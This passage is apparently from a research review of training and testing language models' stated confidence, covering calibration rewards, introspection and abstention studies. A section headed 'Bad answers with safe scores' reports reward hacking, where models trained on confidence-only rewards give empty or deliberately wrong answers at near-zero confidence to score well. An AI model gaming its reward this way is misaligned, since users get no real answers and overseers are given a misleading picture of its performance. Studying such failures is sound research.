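Their remedy is to add supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using the mixed targets described above and equal numbers of examples for each target value. On mathematics, this raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 and cut its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. It also improved both measures for four other reinforcement learning methods. RLCR had improved discrimination without the remedy too, since the untrained model's AUROC on the same tests was 0.72, but this is not apparent from the account of the training run alone.

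The bunching isn't inevitable. Damani and colleagues found that their HotpotQA model used the full range of confidence values, with many between 40% and 80%. They started from a base model, which may not have had such a strong tendency to write high numbers.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, change the reward. They want high coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of answers a user could accept while keeping the error rate among them at 5% or less. Their method, CARE, pools answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that would give the most coverage at each of several risk levels. It then rewards right answers when their confidence is above each threshold and wrong answers when it is below. It also rewards the model for using varied confidence numbers. On mathematics, coverage at 5% risk was 42.4% with CARE and 0.8% with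 RLCR, and both had 73.1% accuracy.

That gap overstates the difference in quality. If a model gives its highest confidence value to 300 of 1,000 answers and 6% of those are wrong, its coverage at 5% risk is zero, because the user has to accept the whole group or none of it. With 4% wrong, coverage would be at least 30%. The error rate averaged over all levels of coverage improved less, from 19.3% to 12.5%.

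CARE's threshold reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. With a fixed threshold, an answer that has a 70% chance of being right earns the highest average reward when the model states 100% confidence. The other parts of the reward discourage this, but CARE trains the model mainly to rank its answers, so the answers it gives with 70% confidence may not be right 70% of the time.

Some runs may also get stuck because the model misreads the confidence scale. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), the stated confidence of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model settled at about 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The model had probably treated the 0–100 scale as 0–10, so its "10" meant complete confidence.

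### Bad answers with safe scores

The loophole in the Brier score is a problem in practice. Damani and colleagues further trained a model, already trained for correctness, on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which reduced its accuracy to zero and its Brier score to zero, the best possible score. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence number, accuracy held at 62.0%, but AUROC was just 0.53.

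*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a similar collapse in models that state their confidence first. The researchers trained a model for correctness and then rewarded only confidence. The reward rose, but the responses became much shorter, and the model began to report confidences such as 0.003 and then ask for more context instead of answering. Their solution was also to train correctness and confidence together.

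Adding a point for correctness doesn't fix every scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which *Rewarding Doubt* uses, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. Even with the added point, a model earns more on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence than by giving its best answer with honest confidence, if that best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model saw at most five draws and had to guess the next one from five options, but could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score chose the invalid answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did only slightly worse than RLCR, so the incentive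 doesn't always lead a model to give deliberately wrong answers.

### A preregistered attempt and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one response what repeated sampling would show. Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the procedure and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

1. Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each.
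2. The number of right answers set the target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.
3. A filter kept only the 1,107 questions for which Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers.
4. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma on the most common answer followed by the target confidence, and trained a control model on the same material with the targets shuffled among the questions.
5. Both models then answered 1,000 new questions.

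The targets measure accuracy over many attempts, not agreement among them, although the paper calls them self-consistency. Ten identical wrong answers would get a target of 5%. Computing the ten-sample signal therefore requires the answer key, which explains its nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999. The model could never compute that signal without the key, so the signal isn't a fair measure of what the training failed to teach the model.

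The preregistered version failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the preset decision rule called for stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the questions that Gemma always got wrong, so most of the remaining targets were 95%, and Gemma learned to keep outputting 95%.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while the control model scored 0.501. Gemma now reported either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right on 22% of the answers it put at 5% and 77% of those it put at 95%. Its reports therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but the percentages were much too extreme.

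Cacioli chose this version after seeing the first one fail, so it doesn't count as a successful preregistered test. Still, the change had a clear rationale, and a gain of 0.22 on 1,000 questions is too large to be explained by chance in selecting the questions. A bigger concern is that the study used only one model and one training run, so the result may not hold for other models or even for another run. Cacioli's later *Making LLMs Say What They Know* covers eight models but takes its targets from a probe, so it doesn't directly replicate this result.

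The shuffled control shows that Gemma learned something about which questions get which targets, but not that it used its own uncertainty, because a model that had learned only which topics it does well on would also beat the control. Gemma got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong, and Cacioli acknowledges that the model may have learned surface features that distinguish the two groups.

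### Lost accuracy

Gemma's accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. It had fallen just as far, to 49.6%, in the version with the filter, so something about the fine-tuning other than training on wrong answers must have caused most of the drop.

Damani and colleagues had a different problem when they gave a model a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so the model still had most of the knowledge.

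When training changes a model's answers, a higher AUROC may partly reflect answers that are easier to judge. Lin and colleagues avoided this by scoring confidence on the answers GPT-3 had given before training. Cacioli similarly suggests training Gemma to repeat its original answer word for word and change only the confidence that follows.

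## Testing what a trained confidence report tracks

Training can improve a model's confidence reports without showing what the model learned to report. Both the topic of a question and how strongly the model favors one answer help predict whether its answer will be right. These clues lead to the same prediction on most questions, so telling which one the model uses requires cases in which they lead to different predictions. Researchers can test the model on questions it consistently gets wrong or on subjects and formats that the training didn't cover, or they can change the model's behavior and check whether its reports change too.

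### Telling accuracy apart from output consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy, then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or output consistency. They used multiple-choice questions, for which both quantities come straight from the probabilities a model gives to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Consistency is

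consistency = 1 − H / log M, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. H, the entropy, is largest when all options are equally probable, which makes consistency 0. If one option has all the probability, consistency is 1.

Suppose the options for Australia's capital are Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Then H = −(0.97 × ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.168. Consistency is 1 − 0.168 / 1.386 = 0.88, but accuracy is only 0.01.

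| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney 0.97, the others 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Canberra 0.97, the others 0.01 each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Sydney 0.55, Canberra 0.40, the others 0.025 each | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| All four 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows distinguish the hypotheses. If reported confidence tracks accuracy, it should be very low in the first row and very high in the second, but if it tracks consistency, it should be the same in both.

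Yax and colleagues used five datasets: general exam questions with four or ten options, medical exam questions with four, and arithmetic questions with four or ten. They reserved whole categories for testing, so, for example, a model tested on ophthalmology had seen no ophthalmology questions in training. The models predicted their accuracy from the question and its options before answering.

The trained "report" in this study is the output of a linear probe on the model's final layer, not a number that the model writes. The researchers added adapters (small sets of extra trainable weights) and trained them and the probe to output the original model's accuracy. The adapted network could no longer answer questions. The results therefore show what such a network can learn to extract, which may be more than a model would state in words.

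Before training, the models' stated percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. The trained readout's correlation was 0.73. Some of that gain may come from replacing a written number with a probe, since both the training and the format changed.

The readout followed different quantities on different subjects. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

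| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, on topics absent from training | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, similar to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the readout was much too high for many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. The other models mostly showed the same pattern. Averaged over all ten models, the readout's correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than its correlation with accuracy on the exam and medical questions. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher.

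A predictor with access to the model's answer probabilities but not the right answer should behave much as the readout did on the medical questions. Suppose that when a model gives one option 97%, that option is right 80% of the time. The model's average accuracy on such questions is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78, so 0.78 is the best prediction for each. That is far too high for the fifth that the model gets wrong, but the predictor cannot distinguish them from the rest. The floor at 25% has a similar explanation, because predicting below-chance accuracy requires evidence that the model's top option is probably wrong.

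### When each signal appears

Models trained on arithmetic gave confidence reports that tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on the exam and medical questions. Models trained on exam or medical questions gave reports that tracked consistency on every test set, including arithmetic.

The two signals also emerged at different times. On the exam and medical questions, the correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then held steady. Later, the readout followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but continued to follow consistency on the test questions. In arithmetic, the readout began to follow accuracy more closely than consistency almost immediately. A trained model scored on questions close to its training set can therefore look much better at spotting its own errors than it will be on other questions.

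The final layer produces the answer probabilities, so a probe there might just copy consistency from them. To check this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The readout still followed consistency more closely than accuracy on the medical questions (0.88 against 0.76), but in arithmetic it no longer followed accuracy more closely than consistency (0.86 against 0.88). Information about consistency is therefore available well before the output, but the readout depended on the later layers to favor accuracy in arithmetic.

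Yax and colleagues describe a confidence report that follows consistency as first-person self-knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare following accuracy to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model answer similar questions. Neither label is well established yet. They did not train a second model to predict the first one's consistency, so some of the apparently first-person signal could come from cues in the question. A correlation of 0.94 would be hard for an outside observer to match, but nobody has measured how well one could predict the model's consistency.

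The arithmetic results are hard to explain with the third-person explanation. All the arithmetic test questions involve multiplying by a one-digit number, and the wrong options usually share the right answer's first and last digits. The readout could learn from past results that long numbers are harder, but this seems less able to explain a correlation of 0.99, which requires the readout to distinguish firm right answers from firm wrong ones. After 108,000 training questions, the adapted network may have learned to do the multiplication itself and detect when the original model would choose wrongly. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same network can learn to name the right option.

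Yax and colleagues also found that the readout followed consistency more closely on test questions that were less like the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49 across 38,581 test questions and five training sets. This may partly reflect a difference between arithmetic and other questions, since the arithmetic test questions most resembled their training set.

Researchers can run the same test on the confidence a model states in words by calculating AUROC only on questions to which the model gives the same answer at least nine times in ten. If stated confidence follows only consistency, it should barely separate right answers from wrong ones on these questions. Two findings suggest this outcome. Xi and colleagues found in a multiple-choice test that stated confidence stayed high on answers that were wrong every time, and Cheang and colleagues found that wrong associations can look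 like correct recall inside a model.

### New subjects and new kinds of question

If training teaches a model to read a general signal of its uncertainty, the benefit should carry over to new subjects and to other ways of asking, such as asking which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of transfer with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

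They built the training targets from agreement among a model's own answers:

1. The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers recorded the most common answer and its share.
2. They replaced that share with the accuracy of all answers that had the same share. On difficult exam questions, for instance, agreement of eight in ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
3. They added random noise of up to 5 percentage points, to discourage the model from memorizing a few values.
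4. They fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by the resulting number.

In the comparison task, the model saw two questions and was trained to choose the one with more agreement among its answers. The training questions came from exams, school mathematics and trivia, and transfer was tested on questions about common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence in single answers.

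| New subject | No training | Trained on single answers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on single answers raised AUROC in all three new subjects, but the average gain of 0.05 was much smaller than the 0.17 on new questions from the training subjects. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on misconceptions, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains in AUROC don't come from easier answers. The study did not include an outside predictor, so the gains could still come from cues to difficulty that apply across subjects.

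Some of the calibration improvements look larger than they would in ordinary use. On school mathematics, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.75 to 0.04, but the researchers had removed many questions on which the model's ten answers all agreed. The remaining questions were harder, so the untrained model's usual high confidence exceeded its accuracy by more.

Training on comparisons did not improve confidence reports on single answers, and training on single answers did not reliably improve comparisons. Llama's results were similar. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one uncertainty signal.

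The tasks also differ in timing, which weakens that conclusion. The model reports its confidence after answering in the single-answer task, but in the comparison task it chooses between the questions before answering either, so a model that had learned to judge finished answers would have none to judge. Another possibility is that both tasks draw on the same signal and each kind of training improves only how the model turns that signal into a particular output.

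Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini its best results on single answers. On the new subjects, the model also got better at choosing the question with more agreement, with its score rising from 0.67 to 0.73. But Llama's score on the same measure fell from 0.69 to 0.66, so joint training doesn't reliably produce a shared signal. Some of the gains from joint training may also have come from the additional examples.

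When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw share of agreement, without converting it to accuracy, AUROC was about the same but ECE was 0.27 worse. The conversion, the only step that used correct answers, corrected the scale of the reports but didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones.

Removing the noise from the targets cut the number of distinct confidence values on trivia from 81 to 12 but had almost no effect on AUROC or ECE. A large number of distinct values is therefore poor evidence that a model is making finer judgments.

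### Whether self-explanations follow changed behavior

A model's self-report can match its behavior because the model memorized a description of that behavior. Such a report should become outdated when the behavior changes. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li instead proposes a causal standard, under which changing either the model's behavior or what it says about itself should change the other.

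Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own computations, and their experiments meet part of this standard. Besides describing features, the models learned to predict whether replacing a hidden state would change an output, and whether removing part of a prompt would change an answer. The researchers ran each intervention to find the correct reply. To ask about a hidden state, they inserted it into the prompt as if it were a token.

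On all three tasks, models explained themselves better than unrelated models explained them. The advantage was larger for whole hidden states, which had not appeared in training, than for individual features. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the state would be active, with 100 as a perfect score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on its own states, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8 on them and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. As with features, much of this gap may come from having to translate between different models' hidden states.

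These experiments trained a copy of a model to explain the original, which stayed fixed. They therefore can't show whether a model's explanations would stay accurate as its own behavior changed.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this directly, mainly with Qwen3-8B. In one task, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked the model how its answer would change without the hint. If the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, the training label is "would change to B". If training happens to alter the model so that it answers B either way, that label is out of date. A model that only learned its labels will still say its answer would change, while a model whose explanations follow its behavior will say it wouldn't change.

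The training minimized

loss = −log p(explanation) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers).

The first term rewards the model for reproducing explanations of the original model's behavior. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to keep the model's answers close to the original model's. The weight λ was usually 1.

The second term reduced changes in behavior but did not eliminate them. On questions where the change made the old explanation wrong, the model's explanation matched its current behavior 79% of the time in the hint task, 82% for moral judgments about Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals of user requests. The researchers call this introspective coupling. Without the second term, behavior changed much more, and the model's explanations fit the original model better than the current one.

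A model's earlier version is nearly identical to it, so this is a demanding test of self-prediction. Guo and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behavior and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time, even though it had learned from out-of-date labels.

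This is strong evidence that the model can use information about itself that a nearly identical model lacks, at least after training. The wider evidence is still mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, treats privileged access as a hypothesis with results for and against it. The model could also succeed through self-simulation, by working out its answers with and without the hint and comparing them. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model is aware of its own processing.

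### How far the coupling extends

The labels can come from a different model. Llama-3.1-8B's behavior matched Qwen's on 53% of questions. When the researchers used only explanations of Llama's behavior as labels, Qwen's explanations still fitted Qwen's own behavior best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

Coupling also extended to behavior that had no explanation labels. The researchers invented nonsense questions about imaginary sciences and trained the model on answers to them, but gave it explanation labels only for ordinary questions. The model then explained its behavior correctly on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A model without the nonsense training could predict this behavior only at chance, so the information needed for the explanations must have come from that training.

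Guo and colleagues suspect that coupling emerges when most labels fit the model's current behavior throughout training. When they directly controlled the share of correct labels, coupling appeared at 70% or higher, and explanations broke down at 60%. But a higher learning rate made the model's behavior drift further from the labels and still strengthened the coupling, which is evidence against their hypothesis.

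### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

If explanations follow behavior because the same processing produces both, changing that processing should change both. Guo and colleagues used pairs of questions that contained the same hint, where removing it would change the model's answer to only one. They copied hidden states from one question to the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They then made the same change while the model was explaining itself and measured how much its explanation changed.

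Across all layers and tokens, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term and 0.20 in the original model. The original model is a weak control because it could hardly explain its behavior, getting only 14% to 18% right across the three tasks. The model trained without the second term is a better control because it had learned to give explanations but did not show coupling.

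The high correlation shows that the same places in the network matter for answers and explanations, but two separate computations could still pass through those places. The result was less clear when Guo and colleagues measured the answer the model would give without the hint, which is what the explanation is partly about. The effects were then correlated when the researchers moved hidden states from a question whose answer would change to one whose answer would not, but not in the other direction. The researchers have no explanation for this difference.

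### Applying the test to confidence

These coupling results concern models' explanations of their behavior, and researchers have not yet shown the same coupling for stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues came close by swapping hidden states, which changed the model's stated confidence while the question and answer stayed the same. But their model had no special confidence training, and they did not test whether its reports changed with its behavior.

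*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* has the most direct evidence on what confidence training changes inside a model. Reinforcement learning cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.383 to 0.049. The researchers then used a logit lens, which shows what the model would output if a given layer were its last. Before training, the model ended up reporting high confidence for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers lowered the reported confidence for many wrong answers.

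The hidden states changed little. The researchers compared how a set of examples was arranged in each layer before and after training, using a measure that equals 1 when the two arrangements are identical, and the measure stayed close to 1 in every layer. In another copy of the model, trained to write an explicit marker of uncertainty during its reasoning, the measure fell steadily in the late layers, even though the two kinds of training had changed the weights by similar amounts.

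The paper interprets this as confidence training sharpening a structure the model already had. That fits the idea that training connects an existing signal to the report, but the measure describes the overall arrangement of hidden states and could miss a small change that strongly affects the confidence number. Even if the structure already existed, it might represent how hard the question looks. The correlation between stated confidence and the share of repeated attempts that were right rose from 0.18 to 0.52 after training, but better recognition of hard questions could also produce that gain.

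Replacing the hidden state at the point where the model writes its confidence number had almost no effect. Replacing states at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect, so the report may draw on information spread across the reasoning. But damaging the reasoning could also disturb the report for unrelated reasons, and the paper describes this evidence as only suggestive.

Zhao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that ordinary chat models have much coupling of this kind. They argue that if stated confidence reflected uncertainty about facts, the circuit that produces it should overlap with the one that recalls facts and should vary with the task. But the circuit they found was much the same across datasets. They suggest comparing models before and after each stage of training, which could also show whether confidence training creates the coupling.

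A coupling experiment on confidence could follow the design that Guo and colleagues used:

1. Train a model to state its confidence, using targets from its original answers and a penalty for changing those answers.
2. Change some of its answers through further training that includes no confidence reports.
3. On those questions, check whether its stated confidence fits the new behavior or the old targets.
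4. Change hidden states and compare the effects on the answer's probability and on stated confidence.

Suppose the model answered "Sydney" nine times in ten when the researchers set its confidence targets, and further training reduces this to five in ten. The model's reported confidence in "Sydney" should fall without any new targets if the report shares a cause with the answer, but stay the same if the model memorized a number for questions of this kind.

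Even a positive result would not mean that the reports track accuracy. If the reports tracked the model's behavior and further training made it answer "Sydney" ten times in ten, its reported confidence in that wrong answer would rise.

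## Testing whether the decision to answer, abstain or ask depends on the report

A model's confidence report could closely match its internal state and still have no effect on what the model does. A person who reads "Sydney, 60% sure" can decide whether to check the answer. An agent that books flights or edits files has to make that kind of decision itself, often with nobody reading its report. The last test is whether a model's choice to answer, abstain or ask for clarification depends on its report, on the internal signal behind the report, or on neither.

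### Three possible arrangements

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" an internal probability of 0.55 but reports 90% confidence, and it is told to answer only if it is at least 75% sure. In a bottleneck arrangement, the internal probability can affect the decision only through the report, so the model answers because 90 is above 75. In a parallel arrangement, the internal probability and the report each affect the decision, so whether the model answers depends on which has more influence. In a disconnected arrangement, neither affects the decision, and the model follows a general tendency to answer or abstain.

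| Arrangement | Researchers change only the report | Researchers change only the signal | The model decides without giving a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Decision changes | Decision stays the same | Decision doesn't follow the signal |
| Parallel | Decision changes | Decision changes | Decision still follows the signal |
| Disconnected | Decision stays the same | Decision stays the same | Decision doesn't follow the signal |

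The quality of the report limits the quality of the decision only in the bottleneck arrangement. In the disconnected arrangement, the model would go on guessing as before even if training made the report perfectly calibrated.

"Report" can mean the written number or the internal evaluation that produces it. If a model decides without writing a number, its decision can't depend on the number, but it might still depend on the evaluation the model would have reported, such as the one Gemma stores just after its answer.

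### Confidence measured before abstention is possible

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The study had four phases:

1. The model chose an answer and had no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's accuracy, and asked for its stated confidence in a separate call.
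2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's hidden states while it chose among the five options.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

Because the researchers measured confidence in the first phase, the option to abstain could not have influenced it.

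GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a small improvement for skipping more than half the questions. Still, each 0.1 increase in its earlier confidence, measured as a probability, made abstaining about 12 percentage points less likely, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 0.77. This confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

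Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability and difficulty. Adding token probability to stated confidence improved the prediction. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence predicted less accurately whether an answer was right.

These results fit the parallel arrangement, but they also fit a decision that depends on a single internal quantity which both measures capture imperfectly. Similarly, two people's guesses at a suitcase's weight can both help predict whether it will exceed the airline's limit. The model stated its confidence in a separate call, so the stated number can't itself have caused the decision. The researchers suggest that both measures draw on a richer internal state. In Gemma, probes on the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated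 confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability, and much of what they explained in each measure was independent of the other.

The prompt in the second phase makes the abstentions harder to interpret. It warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", but every question had a correct option. A model may therefore have abstained because all four options looked wrong, not because it was unsure which one was right. Low confidence in every option could lead to abstention for either reason, so the link between confidence and abstention still holds. But the abstention rates, which ranged from 27% to 82%, are weak evidence of how often these models would abstain in ordinary use. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

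### What steering changed

For the third phase, the researchers compared 25 correct answers for which Gemma had given the chosen option a much higher probability than abstaining with 25 correct answers for which the two probabilities were close. They used the difference in average hidden states between the two groups as a steering direction. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at full strength toward low confidence, and 7.0% at full strength toward high confidence. The accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as it went from answering a third of the questions to answering nearly all of them.

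This shows that a state inside Gemma controls abstention, but it is less clear that the state is confidence. The researchers chose their examples by the gap between answering and abstaining, so the direction probably includes the inclination to abstain itself. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so widening this gap reduces abstention almost by definition. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers. However, that movement is almost the same thing as the decision, so it can't explain much about what caused it.

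A cleaner experiment would take the direction from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and apply it in the second. The researchers had a reason not to do this, since steering usually works best with directions taken from the same kind of prompt. Even so, Gemma wrote no confidence number before deciding, so the steering changed its decisions without first changing a written report.

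### Games that need no self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided confidence reports by adapting methods from experiments on animals, which can't give such reports. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has done on earlier questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it finds hard.

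Ackerman had already given each model the same questions in an ordinary test, which showed whether it answered correctly and, for some models, how widely it spread its probability over the options. Both served as measures of the model's uncertainty. Ackerman then controlled for cues such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. Across 17 models and four question sets, the remaining correlation between earlier correctness and the choice to answer was at most about 0.3. The correlation between the spread of probabilities and that choice reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation left after the controls.

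Cues in the question often affected the decision at least as much as the model's uncertainty did, and these cues sometimes misled the models. Several models were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. General tendencies also affected the decision, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned toward answering questions themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

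Models might decide without monitoring their uncertainty if the possible answers simply compete with the word for delegating and a strong answer wins. Ackerman found that models could also succeed when they had to write only whether they would answer or delegate, which makes this explanation less likely. But a model could still work out its answer internally and use the strength of that answer to decide.

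In the second game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but it isn't shown that answer. To do well, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when told that their reply had been lost in transmission. The best models made only about half the extra changes that perfect self-prediction would produce. When they did change, most of them usually switched to what had been their second choice. This game mainly tests how well models predict their own answers, so it is less relevant to confidence, but it also shows models acting on information about themselves without reporting it.

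The results of both games are evidence that the internal uncertainty signal can affect the decision directly, without passing through the written report. This effect appears weak, and other influences can easily outweigh it.

### Abstention caused by the prompt

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models true-or-false logic problems that all had definite answers. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. When the third option was an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", they chose it nearly as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding an extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

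The researchers then took the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models got about 66% of them right, more than the 50% expected from guessing. When asked to explain their abstentions, however, the models gave reasons to do with the question rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases.

The abstentions were still somewhat related to uncertainty. The models had scored about 79% across all the true-or-false questions, so the ones they abstained on were harder for them than average. The two datasets also contain problems whose official answer is "Unknown", though Ling and colleagues had left these out of the main test. Models familiar with this kind of logic problem might therefore treat any extra word among the options as meaning "can't be determined". An extra option seems to make models abstain more readily and describe their own uncertainty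 as a defect in the question.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured how much a prompt's wording affects abstention compared with the threshold it states. The study used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. When the prompt told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When one extra line told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

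Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have led to many more abstentions, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. A model that followed the rule and had a fixed belief about its chance of being right would never do this, but one version did so on up to 40% of its questions.

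Moon also checked whether the models' decisions agreed with their stated confidence, and the two seemed almost unrelated. If the models had followed the rule, they would have answered every question on which their confidence was above the threshold and none on which it was below. They answered questions above the threshold only about 6 percentage points more often than those below it, and whether any difference was detectable depended on how Moon graded the answers.

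### Deciding under a penalty

Users are more likely to know what a mistake would cost them than what confidence threshold they want. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, introduced a test called RiskEval, in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

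c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ = c(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering is worthwhile when this is at least zero, so the model should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is at least 50% sure. With a penalty of 10, it needs to be at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure, and with a penalty of 100, about 99%.

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty up to 100 for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made no difference.

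The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the rule to the models' stated confidence. The table shows some results from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The scores are averages over penalties of 10 or more, scaled so that the largest penalties don't dominate.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's decisions | Score with the rule |
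|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved every model's score, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to use it. But every score in the table, and those of the other five models, was still below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. If the reports had been well calibrated, the rule could not have lost points on average, because it allows an answer only when the expected score is zero or better. So the reports must have been too high on many of the questions the rule allowed the models to answer.

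Much of the improvement may come from abstaining more often. GPT-5 nano did best under the rule and had the lowest average confidence, so few of its answers would have cleared 91%. Both the report and the decision failed on these questions. A model that acted on its stated confidence would have lost fewer points, but it would still have done worse than one that abstained on every question.

The results also don't prove that decisions ignore confidence. A model that answers whenever it is more than 5% sure would be using its confidence, but it would respond the same way to penalties of 10 and 100. To check for this, researchers would have to hold the penalty fixed and compare how often the model abstains at different levels of confidence, which is difficult when the model hardly ever abstains.

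### Why thresholds seem to work better than penalties

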